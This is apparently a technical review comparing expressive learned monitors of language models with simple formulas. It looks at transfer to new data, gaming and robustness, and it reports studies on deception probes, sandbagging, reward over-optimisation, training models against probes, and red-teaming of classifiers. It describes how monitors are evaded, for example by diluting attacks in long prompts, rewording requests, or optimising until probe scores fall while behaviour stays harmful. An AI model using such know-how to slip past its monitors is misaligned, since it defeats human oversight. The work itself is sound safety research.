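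CHARM still leads the tuned version on all four measures, and its lead on NQ is substantial. But CHARM's search grid contains 576 combinations of settings, such as width, depth and learning rate, compared with 12 for Lookback Lens. The larger search gave CHARM more chances to find a good configuration, but it does not make the test scores unfair, because the test data played no part in choosing the settings.

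On Math, a much simpler monitor performed about as well as attention-only CHARM. It uses a fixed rule to average self-attention scores over each token's neighbours in the graph, then averages the results over the response and applies logistic regression. Its AUROC was 77.4%, compared with 76.5% for CHARM, a difference within the variation between CHARM's training runs.

### Learned monitors that lose to an average

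The clearest cases of a learned monitor doing worse than a formula it could imitate come from contamination detection. The simplest score for that task is the loss score, which is the average log probability of a text's tokens and has no trained parameters. In the 2025 version of their paper, Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared this score with LOS-Net and with two learned monitors that receive only part of LOS-Net's input: the probability and rank of each token in the text. One is a plain neural network and the other is a transformer like LOS-Net's.

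The loss score is a simple function of the token probabilities, so a large enough version of any of the three networks can approximate it if text length is limited and the probabilities stay above some minimum. The table gives AUROC on BookMIA.

| Monitor | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-12B | Llama-13B | Llama-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss score | 67.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 89.2 |
| Plain network, partial input | 56.3 | 57.2 | 66.6 | 83.9 |
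| Transformer, partial input | 79.6 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| LOS-Net | 90.7 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 95.6 |

The plain network did worse than the loss score on all four language models, by as much as 19 points. The transformer did worse on three of the four. LOS-Net, which has the largest function class, outperformed the loss score on all four.

On three of the models, performance therefore fell and then rose as the class grew. LOS-Net can represent the partial-input transformer by putting zero weight on the remaining probabilities, and that transformer can approximate the loss score. On Llama-13B, AUROC was 76.2% for the loss score, 74.7% for the transformer and 91.0% for LOS-Net. The extra probabilities were informative enough to outweigh any extra overfitting from the larger class.

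A shortage of independent data may explain the losses. BookMIA has 9,870 excerpts, but they come from only 100 books, and all excerpts from a book have the same label. Bar-Shalom and colleagues put 80% of the books in the training set and 20% in the test set. A network can therefore do well in training by learning features specific to at most 80 books, which are of little use on the other 20. The loss score has no trained parameters, so it can't overfit in this way. The small number of test books also makes all the scores less certain than the reported standard deviations suggest, because these measure only the variation between training runs.

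The same monitors did better when they had more independent examples. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained them to detect hallucinations, using 10,000 responses per dataset, with three datasets and three language models. Both partial-input networks outperformed the mean, minimum and maximum token probability in all nine combinations of dataset and model, though once by only a quarter of a point. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ as well as the sample sizes, but it is consistent with the idea that a flexible monitor needs more data before it outperforms a formula.

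Difficulty in training is another possible cause. A network that receives raw probabilities gets almost the same input for a token with probability 0.001 as for one with probability 0.000001. Their logarithms are −6.9 and −13.8, so the loss score differs greatly between them. A network can represent a function that separates them, but only with extremely steep slopes near zero, which gradient descent may be slow to find.

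### Representable but not learnable

Sometimes no efficient training method can find a function that the class contains, however much data it has. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved the classical result of this kind in 1989, using cryptography.

The argument can start from RSA encryption. Anyone can choose a random number, encrypt it with a public key, and record the encrypted number and whether the original was odd or even. Repeating this gives unlimited labelled examples. Someone with the secret key can quickly compute the label from the encrypted number, so a fairly small circuit with the key built in gets every label right. A function class that includes this circuit has zero approximation error.

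Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn from such examples to predict the label even slightly better than chance. An eavesdropper could then generate the examples from the public key, run the algorithm and recover encrypted messages without the secret key. If RSA is secure, no such algorithm exists, whatever form its predictions take. Kearns and Valiant proved similar results for several simple classes, including shallow circuits that closely resemble small neural networks.

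A moderate number of examples would be enough to identify a good circuit of limited size if one could search through all the candidates. That search takes too long, so the failure comes entirely from optimisation, not from estimation error. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, applies this reasoning to probes and proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are targets on which every polynomial-time probe fails.

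Such targets are extreme cases. An average log probability is nothing like a decryption function, so too few books or poorly scaled inputs are far more likely to explain the defeats on BookMIA. It is unknown whether a sign of deliberate deception in a model's activations would be as easy to learn as an average log probability.

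## Does a more expressive monitor hold up on unfamiliar data?

A deployed monitor will encounter data that its developers never sampled, such as new topics, much longer prompts or a newer language model. Collecting more examples reduces overfitting, but it may not help with these shifts if all the examples come from the same source. Expressivity alone doesn't predict how well a monitor will perform on such data. In some experiments the larger function class performs much better, and in others it performs worse than a formula with no trained parameters.

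### Why equally good fits can disagree

Suppose a developer trains a monitor to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Every harmful training prompt asks for working attack code, and none of the harmless ones do. Asking for attack code is a lasting cue, because it is what makes the prompt harmful. The harmful prompts also all happen to be short, while the harmless ones are all long, so shortness is an accidental cue.

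A monitor that reads both cues can flag or pass each of their four combinations, so there are 16 possible rules. Four of these rules classify every training prompt correctly. The table shows their errors on new data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, where half of the prompts in each group are short.

| Flag a prompt if it | Training error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| asks for attack code | 0% | 0% |
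| is short | 0% | 50% |
| asks for attack code and is short | 0% | 25% |
| asks for attack code or is short | 0% | 25% |

The training data contain no long attacks and no short harmless requests, so all four rules fit the data equally well, and they would still be tied with ten times as many prompts from the same source. A monitor that could use only the first cue would have to use the first rule. But a small class helps only if its rules use the right cue. A monitor that could use only length would get half of the new prompts wrong, and a larger class would at least include a better rule.

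The same holds in general. Let $R_Q(f)$ be the error of monitor $f$ on the new data, and let $F_\varepsilon$ be the members of class $F$ whose training error is at most $\varepsilon$. If $G$ contains $F$ exactly, and at least one member of $F$ fits that well, then

$$\inf_{g\in G_\varepsilon}R_Q(g)\ \le\ \inf_{f\in F_\varepsilon}R_Q(f)\ \le\ \sup_{f\in F_\varepsilon}R_Q(f)\ \le\ \sup_{g\in G_\varepsilon}R_Q(g).$$

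The larger class of monitors includes every good fit to the training data that the smaller class has, and perhaps more. On new data, its best such fit therefore does at least as well as the smaller class's best, and its worst does at least as badly as the smaller class's worst. Knowing that one class contains the other doesn't tell us which fit training will produce.

### Hallucination detectors on new datasets

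Frasca and colleagues trained detectors on the question-answering set NQ and tested them on CNN's news summaries, then did the reverse. The table gives AUROC.

| Monitor | NQ to CNN (%) | CNN to NQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, tuned | 68.6 | 62.0 |
| Linear probe, layer 24 | 63.4 | 63.8 |
| CHARM | 64.1 | 65.5 |

CHARM beat Lookback Lens on both CNN and NQ when trained and tested on the same dataset. It lost by 4.5 points when trained on NQ and tested on CNN, but won by 3.5 in the reverse direction. In the CNN tests, switching to the other training dataset lowered CHARM's score by 11.3 points and Lookback Lens's by only 5.8. In the NQ tests, the drops were similar, at 9.3 and 9.9 points.

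The balance of attention between prompt and response may be a cue that carries over to new data, and CHARM may also have learned patterns specific to question answering. The reverse result doesn't fit this explanation well, and two datasets are too few to settle it. The comparison also doesn't test containment, because the trained CHARM's attention threshold prevents it from reproducing Lookback Lens.

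A change in text length hurt performance less. Frasca and colleagues trained CHARM on CNN texts of up to about 1,200 tokens and tested it on texts of up to about 2,700. Its AUROC was 74.5%, against 73.9% for Lookback Lens, a lead smaller than the standard deviation across CHARM's training runs (0.7 points). Its AUPR was 21.6%, against 18.9% for Lookback Lens.

GURI and LOS-Net allow a cleaner comparison, because GURI contains a LOS-Net that reads the same probabilities. Goldshtein and colleagues transferred both between three question-answering datasets without retraining. They also report a simple confidence score, which is the mean, minimum or maximum of the token probabilities or their logarithms. In HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the model receives only a question, while in NQ-WC it also receives a passage with relevant information.

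| Datasets | Monitored model | Confidence (%) | LOS-Net (%) | GURI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | Same | 62.3 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | Different | 62.3 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Between NQ-WC and either of the others | Same | 59.1 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| Between NQ-WC and either of the others | Different | 59.1 | 51.6 | 51.0 |

With the model fixed, GURI kept a 3.8-point lead over LOS-Net in transfers between the two similar datasets. In transfers involving NQ-WC, both learned monitors fell almost to chance, and GURI's extra capacity gave no benefit. The confidence score did better than either, but Goldshtein and colleagues chose among its variants using labelled data from the target dataset, which the transferred monitors did not have.

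### Moving a monitor to another language model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LOS-Net to detect contamination in one language model and applied it unchanged to others. In 10 of 12 transfers on the BookMIA excerpts, it beat every method that doesn't need a second language model for comparison. In three of the 12, it also beat the methods that do.

LOS-Net transferred less well in hallucination detection, where it beat chance but not simple probability scores. The architecture was the same in both experiments, so its expressivity can't explain the difference in transfer. In BookMIA, the excerpts and their labels stay the same for every model, so a monitor could transfer by picking up any difference between older and newer books that shows in every model's probabilities. In hallucination detection, the text and labels change with the model, because each model writes its own answers and makes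 its own mistakes.

A little training on the new setting recovered most of the lost performance. After ten passes over labelled data from the target, which took less than a minute, LOS-Net beat the best untrained score in 15 of 18 transfers between models and in 15 of 18 between datasets. It usually also beat a LOS-Net trained from scratch for the same ten passes, so the earlier training helped. But this requires labels from the new setting, which operators often lack when a new model comes out.

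GURI needed no such repair in most cases. Goldshtein and colleagues applied it to a different model on the same dataset, and it beat a transferred LOS-Net in 17 of 18 cases. Its average lead on each dataset was between 11 and 14 points, compared with 7 points when neither monitor was transferred. GURI also beat the new model's own confidence score in 17 cases, while LOS-Net did so in seven.

The larger class clearly performed better here, but it also had more information. GURI encodes a token such as "small" the same way whichever model produced it, whereas a probability of 0.6 may mean different things in an overconfident model and a cautious one. Recognising refusals may also help, since their wording is similar across models.

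GURI lost to LOS-Net only once, but by a wide margin. When trained on answers from Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, and tested on Llama's HotpotQA answers, it scored 49.7%, while LOS-Net scored 59.6%. Goldshtein and colleagues ruled out missing token codes as the cause but found no other explanation.

### Attention probes on real conversations

The experiments so far concern hallucination and contamination, and their findings may not apply to safety probes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested several such probes on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They trained the probes for high-stakes conversations on short synthetic prompts and tested them on Anthropic-HH, a set of real multi-turn conversations.

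On held-out synthetic prompts, an attention probe reached an AUROC of 99.6% and a mean-pooled linear probe reached 99.3%. On Anthropic-HH, the linear probe did better, scoring 77.4% to the attention probe's 75.5%, even though the attention probe can represent any function the linear probe can.

This two-point difference comes from one model with eight billion parameters, so it is weak evidence that attention pooling transfers worse. Bajwa and Poesio report that McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached about 96% on the same conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model, and they suggest that model size explains the gap of some 20 points. But they also cite a direct test in which McKenzie and colleagues' probe improved only from 88.7% to 91.6% between an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model. Differences in training probably matter as well.

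Results for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, show when learned pooling helps. In these data, sycophantic and candid replies share a template and differ mainly in the last word, such as "Germany" instead of "Kyrgyzstan". Mean pooling dilutes that word with the rest of the reply, while an attention probe can learn to focus on it. The attention probe beat both mean-pooled probes on the familiar topics and on a new one, arithmetic. The new topic used the same template, so the cue stayed in the same place, whereas in the high-stakes conversations the relevant words can be anywhere.

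### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed account of a shift that matters in deployment, from short prompts to long ones. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. For the test, they hid attack requests in long prompts filled with code repositories, placing each request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

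Averaging fails on such prompts because the attack is a tiny part of the text. If 100 attack tokens score 10 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack. An attention probe that learned its weights on short prompts can dilute the attack in the same way.

The MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation into a vector $y_j$, and the probe then computes

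$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j),$$

where $v_h$ is the learned value vector of head $h$. Each head uses only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute an attack.

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short validation prompts. The last column shows the overall error across all their test sets. This error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks.

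| Probe | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) | Overall error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.76 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |

In the paper's results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks. The paper's text describes the opposite weakness, overtriggering on long contexts.

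MultiMax cut the misses from 87.88% to 0.4% with a smaller function class. An attention head can approximate a maximum on texts up to any fixed length, so an attention probe with the same token network and number of heads can approximate any MultiMax probe on those texts. But MultiMax can't average a long text as an attention probe can, because with ten heads, at most ten tokens affect its output at once. This restriction rules out the diluted averages that failed on long prompts.

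But MultiMax also produced more false alarms, because a longer text gives the maximum score more chances to be high by accident. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of pushing the score over the threshold. A 1,000-token prompt then causes a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 8.6% of the time. MultiMax flagged 7.76% of the harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%. MultiMax's overall error was higher than the attention probe's.

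The researchers selected a rolling attention probe for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest window average. An attack stands out within its own window, while a single odd token usually has less influence than it would on a maximum over individual tokens. The probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts. Its overall error was lower than the attention probe's in more than 99.6% of resampled comparisons, which drew from 100 training runs of each design.

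Better training data worked about as well as changing the architecture. The ordinary attention probe had the lowest overall error of any probe once its training included long prompts, but this training took 22 times as much compute. A designer can therefore either add data that rule out fits that generalize badly or choose an architecture that can't express them.

Another result from the same study favours the larger class. On short prompts disguised with known jailbreaks, which were absent from the training data, the attention probe missed 2.4% of attacks, while the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.48%. But poor training of the linear probe may explain part of this gap. On public datasets, the researchers' linear probes did much worse than logistic regression from earlier work, which they blame on training settings tuned for larger probes.

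### What decides whether a probe transfers

Similarity between the training data and the new data can matter more than the choice of probe. Bajwa and Poesio trained five deception probes on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on two new datasets. In the first, as in training, the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the instructions differed. Four of the five probes scored above 95% on it. In the second, Roleplaying, the replies themselves differed, and the best probe scored 70.6%.

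Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined what goes wrong inside the probe. They trained linear probes on Roleplaying, again with Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the probes on data that included reports in which a model may conceal insider trading and cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation.

Their method uses principal components, which are the directions in which the training activations vary most. An ordinary linear probe can give any weight to any direction. Yoo and Skapars instead restricted the weights to a chosen set $S$ of components:

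$$w=\sum_{k\in S}c_k\,u_k ,$$

where $u_k$ is component $k$ and training finds the numbers $c_k$. Every such probe is also an ordinary linear probe, so the restriction only shrinks the function class.

To find a good set, they started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The weights still came from Roleplaying alone. They needed only about 15 components for the insider-trading reports and 14 for sandbagging.

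| Probe | Insider-trading reports (%) | Sandbagging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Roleplaying, all directions | 70.6 | 60.6 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen by a language model | 88.1 | 66.2 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen with target labels | 92.9 | 83.2 |
| Trained on the target dataset, top 100 components | 93.6 | 86.9 |

The restricted probes came close to probes trained on the new data. The unrestricted class also contained these better probes, but training on Roleplaying produced a worse one. Keeping the components with the most variance didn't work on these two datasets. Keeping those with the most weight in the original probe didn't work either, which suggests that the probe relied most on directions specific to Roleplaying.

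The results in the third row are an upper bound because choosing those components required labels, which an operator facing a new kind of deception does not have. For the second row, Yoo and Skapars had a language model examine the training texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and rate how likely the contrast between them was to apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 top-rated components. This method used no data from the new setting and closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. The experiments cover one model, one training dataset and only linear probes, so the approach may not work as well elsewhere.

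Changing a probe's inputs can have a similar effect. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes linear probes whose inputs are the angles between a text's activations and those of a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. Neither these probes nor ordinary linear probes are a special case of the other, since angles discard the size of an activation and a linear score depends on it. When transferred from one collection of mathematics problems to another, the anchored probes reached 75.3%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary ones. Between two safety datasets, the anchored probes had no advantage, reaching 77.9% compared with 78.3% for ordinary ones.

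Anchored probes also work across models with activations of different sizes, though not always. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 52.4% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance, while probes of the same kind trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 78.5%. The class therefore contained a useful probe for GPT-OSS-20B, but training on data from the other models didn't produce it.

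A containment proof can show that the larger class contains a good function for the new setting if the smaller class does, but not that training will find it, so the proof doesn't predict transfer. Of two linear probes with the same inputs and training dataset, the one from the smaller class scored 92.9% on the insider-trading reports and the one from the larger class scored 70.6%.

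## Is a more expressive monitor easier to game?

Gaming happens when people or a training process select inputs or behaviour for their low monitor scores, so that the score no longer reflects what the monitor should detect. Distribution shift, by contrast, is often unintentional. A user might reword a flagged request until it passes. A developer might penalise a language model for high monitor scores during training, which can lower the scores without removing the behaviour. Users can change only the text the model reads, but training can also change the activations a text produces.

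Containment proofs don't address either kind of pressure. An attention probe with a zero query is exactly a mean-pooled linear probe, so any text that fools one fools the other. With other parameters, the same architecture could be much harder or much easier to fool.

### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, measure robustness by the worst case around each input. Let $U(x)$ be the set of altered versions of input $x$ that an attacker can reach, and let $y$ be the correct label. The robust error of a monitor $f$ is

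$$R_U(f)=\Pr\left[\,f(z)\neq y\ \text{ for some } z\in U(x)\,\right].$$

As with unfamiliar data, if one class of monitors contains another, the best monitor in the larger class is at least as robust as the best in the smaller class, and the worst is at least as fragile. If the larger class can only approximate the monitors in the smaller one, the claim about the best monitors needs an error bound that covers every input.

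Even two monitors from the same class can differ greatly in robustness. A linear monitor computes $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and flags the text if the result is positive. The smallest shift in the activations that brings a text to the decision boundary has length

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose that every harmful text has the activations (1, 0.1) and every harmless one has (−1, −0.1). All four monitors below have $b=0$ and classify every text correctly.

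| Monitor | Weights | Score of a harmful text | Weight norm | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 10) | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| C | (1, 10) | 2 | 10.05 | 0.2 |
| D | (1, 0.1) | 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

Monitors A and B agree on the score of every text, so no test on unaltered texts can distinguish them. Yet an attacker needs a shift ten times as large to fool A as to fool B. Monitors C and D use both activations, while A uses only the first. The class of monitors that can use both contains every monitor that can use only the first. The extra input makes C five times easier to fool than A, but makes D slightly harder to fool than A.

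These distances are for an attacker who can shift the activations in any direction. A user who controls only the text may be unable to produce the shortest shift, so the distance is a lower limit on the change needed.

### Extra inputs and steep scores

A more expressive monitor can be easier to game because each additional input gives an attacker something else to influence. GURI takes token identities as input as well as probabilities, so rewording that leaves the probabilities unchanged can alter GURI's score but not LOS-Net's.

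A larger class also usually includes steeper functions. For a nonlinear monitor, the Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the steepest slope anywhere, replaces the weight norm, so a shift of size $\delta$ changes the score by at most $L\delta$. A linear term $z$ has slope 1 everywhere, while $z^5$, which a degree-five polynomial classifier can include, has slope 5 at $z=1$ and 80 at $z=2$. An attacker who pushes the activations beyond their usual range can therefore change the score sharply with a small further shift.

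Simple formulas can also be steep. For example, a count of improbable tokens jumps when a token's probability crosses the cut-off. A learned monitor that only approximates the count will be less steep at that point.

### When users respond to the monitor

A fixed public formula is also easy to game because everyone knows what to change. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes. That number correlates with success at school, but parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

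They model this as a game in which the Jury publishes a classifier and the Contestant may then alter the input. The Contestant's payoff is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus a penalty for any alteration. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is therefore worthwhile if the penalty is less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the original inputs.

When there is only one feature, the Jury can respond to gaming by moving the threshold. Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.1. A family will buy up to 19 books to get in, so a threshold of 100 admits families that started with 81 or more. A threshold of 119 admits exactly those that started with at least 100. Hardt and colleagues tested classifiers designed to account for gaming on spam from a Brazilian social network. These classifiers outperformed a standard one even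 when there was only a little gaming.

Anyone who can run the monitored model can compute Min-K% or the Lookback ratio and see how changing the text affects the score. A developer can keep a learned monitor's weights secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. The developer can also retrain a learned monitor, but can only adjust the threshold of a formula without parameters.

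*Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies more expressive classifiers in this game. If the boundary is linear, users who can move by up to a distance $\alpha$ all move in the same direction, which in effect shifts the boundary by $\alpha$. The designer can shift it back. A curved boundary may change shape in ways that no designer can undo.

For example, suppose a monitor passes texts when some feature is between 0.4 and 0.6, and users can move the feature by up to 0.3 in either direction. In effect, the monitor passes everything from 0.1 to 0.9. Even a monitor that passes only a single value would let through a band 0.6 wide. If harmless texts occupy a band narrower than that, with harmful texts on both sides, no monitor can pass all the harmless texts and stop all the harmful ones, although a neural network could easily separate them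 if users didn't game it.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that universal approximators are no longer universal once users respond to them. Gaming therefore removes some of the benefit of expressivity, although a larger class of monitors can still match the best monitor in a smaller class it contains. Training can also account for users' responses. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) do this for nonlinear classifiers in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* and report better accuracy under gaming on common datasets.

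### When robustness needs a larger class

Two theoretical results suggest that a small class of monitors can itself be an obstacle to robustness. Montasser and colleagues prove that some very simple classes, with a VC dimension of at most 1, cannot be learned robustly by any rule that must choose a monitor from the class. For any number of training examples, they construct a class for which every such rule can fail on some data source. A monitor in the class has zero robust error on that source, but the rule has at least a one-in-seven chance of choosing one with a robust error above one eighth.

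A simplified version of the construction shows why. Every monitor in the class catches all harmful texts in their original wording, but each misses one rewording of some of them. No two monitors miss the same rewording. A developer can test every rewording of the training texts and choose a monitor that catches them all, but that monitor may still miss rewordings of other texts. A majority vote among any three monitors catches everything, because at most one of the three misses any given rewording. The vote is usually not in the class.

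Montasser and colleagues also prove that a learning rule can robustly learn any class with finite VC dimension if it may output predictors outside that class. The number of examples their method needs can grow exponentially with that dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that the number grows linearly for bagging, which trains predictors on random resamples of the data and combines their votes. These results favour a larger class only if it adds the right functions. A proof that CHARM contains Lookback Lens doesn't show that CHARM also contains a more robust detector.

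The other result concerns size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study models that fit noisy training labels more closely than the noise level, which means that they have partly memorised random errors. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters, they prove that the steepest slope must be at least of the order

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

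up to logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level and $\varepsilon$ is how far the training error falls below it. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in a suitable way and that the parameters are not enormous.

With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, about 10,000 parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but the square root is then 10, and reducing it to 1 takes a million parameters. A small model that memorises noise must therefore be steep. A large one can be smooth, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will be.

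For probes, this is a weak argument for expressivity. A developer can avoid the trade-off by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. A linear probe with far fewer weights than examples usually can't memorise the noise anyway. The known constants are also too weak to give useful numbers for most monitors. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, but it requires at least about 2.4 million examples for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence.

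### Reward models under optimisation

Reward models are the closest measured case of training pressure on a learned score. A reward model learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers then train a language model to score highly on it. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

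Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its judgments. Then they optimised answers against the small models and tracked the gold score. When they generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

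$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.125 moves the peak from $d=2$ to $d=4$ and doubles the best gold score, from 1 to 2.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. But they were also more accurate, and Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, regardless of size. If so, a larger model is more robust only because it is more accurate, and more data could have the same effect. The larger models also started from stronger pretrained language models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the size of the function class. The models that produced the answers were too weak to manipulate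 the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for models that can.

More recent work has clarified the role of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $q$ is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit.

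The bound holds for every way of using the comparisons, so in this setting no reward model can exceed it, no matter how expressive it is. But the proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent. Under that assumption, comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model is mainly meant to generalise to new answers.

The predicted growth still matched experiments with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With noise-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. This growth is slow, since increasing $M$ from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

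Evidence on the effect of size alone is mixed. In *WorldPM* (2025), preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters became consistently better at identifying deceptive features in answers as size and training data increased. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight public reward models from several developers on pairs of answers, where one answer is good and the other exploits a weakness in reward models. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit. *WorldPM* varied size within one training programme, while the models in *HARVE* also differ in training data and methods, which may outweigh the effect of size.

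### Training against probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains two language models directly against probes. Both models readily complied with harmful requests before this training. At each step, each model wrote replies, probes scored its activations, and training adjusted the model to lower those scores. A second term in the training objective kept each model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

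With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero but the replies stayed harmful, whether the probes were linear or nonlinear and whether there was one or several. When the researchers instead updated the probes after every step, using the changed model's activations, harmfulness fell substantially. Updating the probes mattered more than which functions they could compute.

Among the updated probes, the more expressive ones did somewhat better. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe. It reached 0.75 with a detector that raises an alarm when any of 16 linear probes does. This detector can represent any single linear probe, because all 16 can be identical. With a nonlinear version of the 16-probe detector, honesty reached 0.70. The test had only 100 prompts, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.75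 could easily be chance.

New linear probes trained on the altered models detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes on the original models. But the reduction in harmfulness was partly superficial, because many replies to harmful requests became garbled or changed the subject, and at most 1% were explicit refusals.

Monitors are hard to compare fairly under training pressure. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) gives each monitor's penalty the same weight, but according to the paper this does not mean equal pressure, because the monitors' scores have different units and only the probe's penalty also acts directly on the activations. A monitor that seems robust may simply have faced weaker optimisation.

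### Monitors under red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs try to get past a system's safeguards to find its weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyber-misuse monitors on attack requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise them. The table compares the results with those for publicly known jailbreaks. The probe in the third row is trained with attention weights but takes the maximum over tokens when in use.

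| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed (%) | Rewritten attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 70.48 | 47.56 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 2.40 | 43.39 | 0.0 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.8 | 3.94 | 43.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 8.74 | 20.65 | 0.7 |

The attention probe led the linear probe by 68 points on known jailbreaks but by only about four on the rewritten attacks. So a large advantage on one set of attacks may be a poor predictor of the advantage on another. The probe in the third row missed very few attacks of either kind, but it flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Miss rates are therefore comparable only between monitors with similar false-positive rates.

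Kramár and colleagues made the final set of what they call adaptive attacks by rewriting each request once, because a more elaborate search with feedback worked no better. All monitors faced the same attacks, so the test doesn't show how well each would hold up against an attacker who had studied that monitor.

Human red teamers can adapt to the system they face. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two text-based safeguards at Anthropic. One used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, while the other used a single classifier that read both together. Reading them together can reveal harmful meaning that neither shows alone, so the single classifier's advantage comes from information as well as expressivity.

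Red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first system and two in 226,000 queries to the second. The second rate is about half the first, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the second system would occur about a quarter of the time. The second system also used a larger model to check outputs. The four attacks that worked on every target question for the first system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one for the second took 100 hours, though these are again few cases.

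*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that, without explicit safety training, larger text classifiers were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. When developers trained models on attacks against them (adversarial training), larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. Attackers still gained more from extra computation than defenders did at every size tested.

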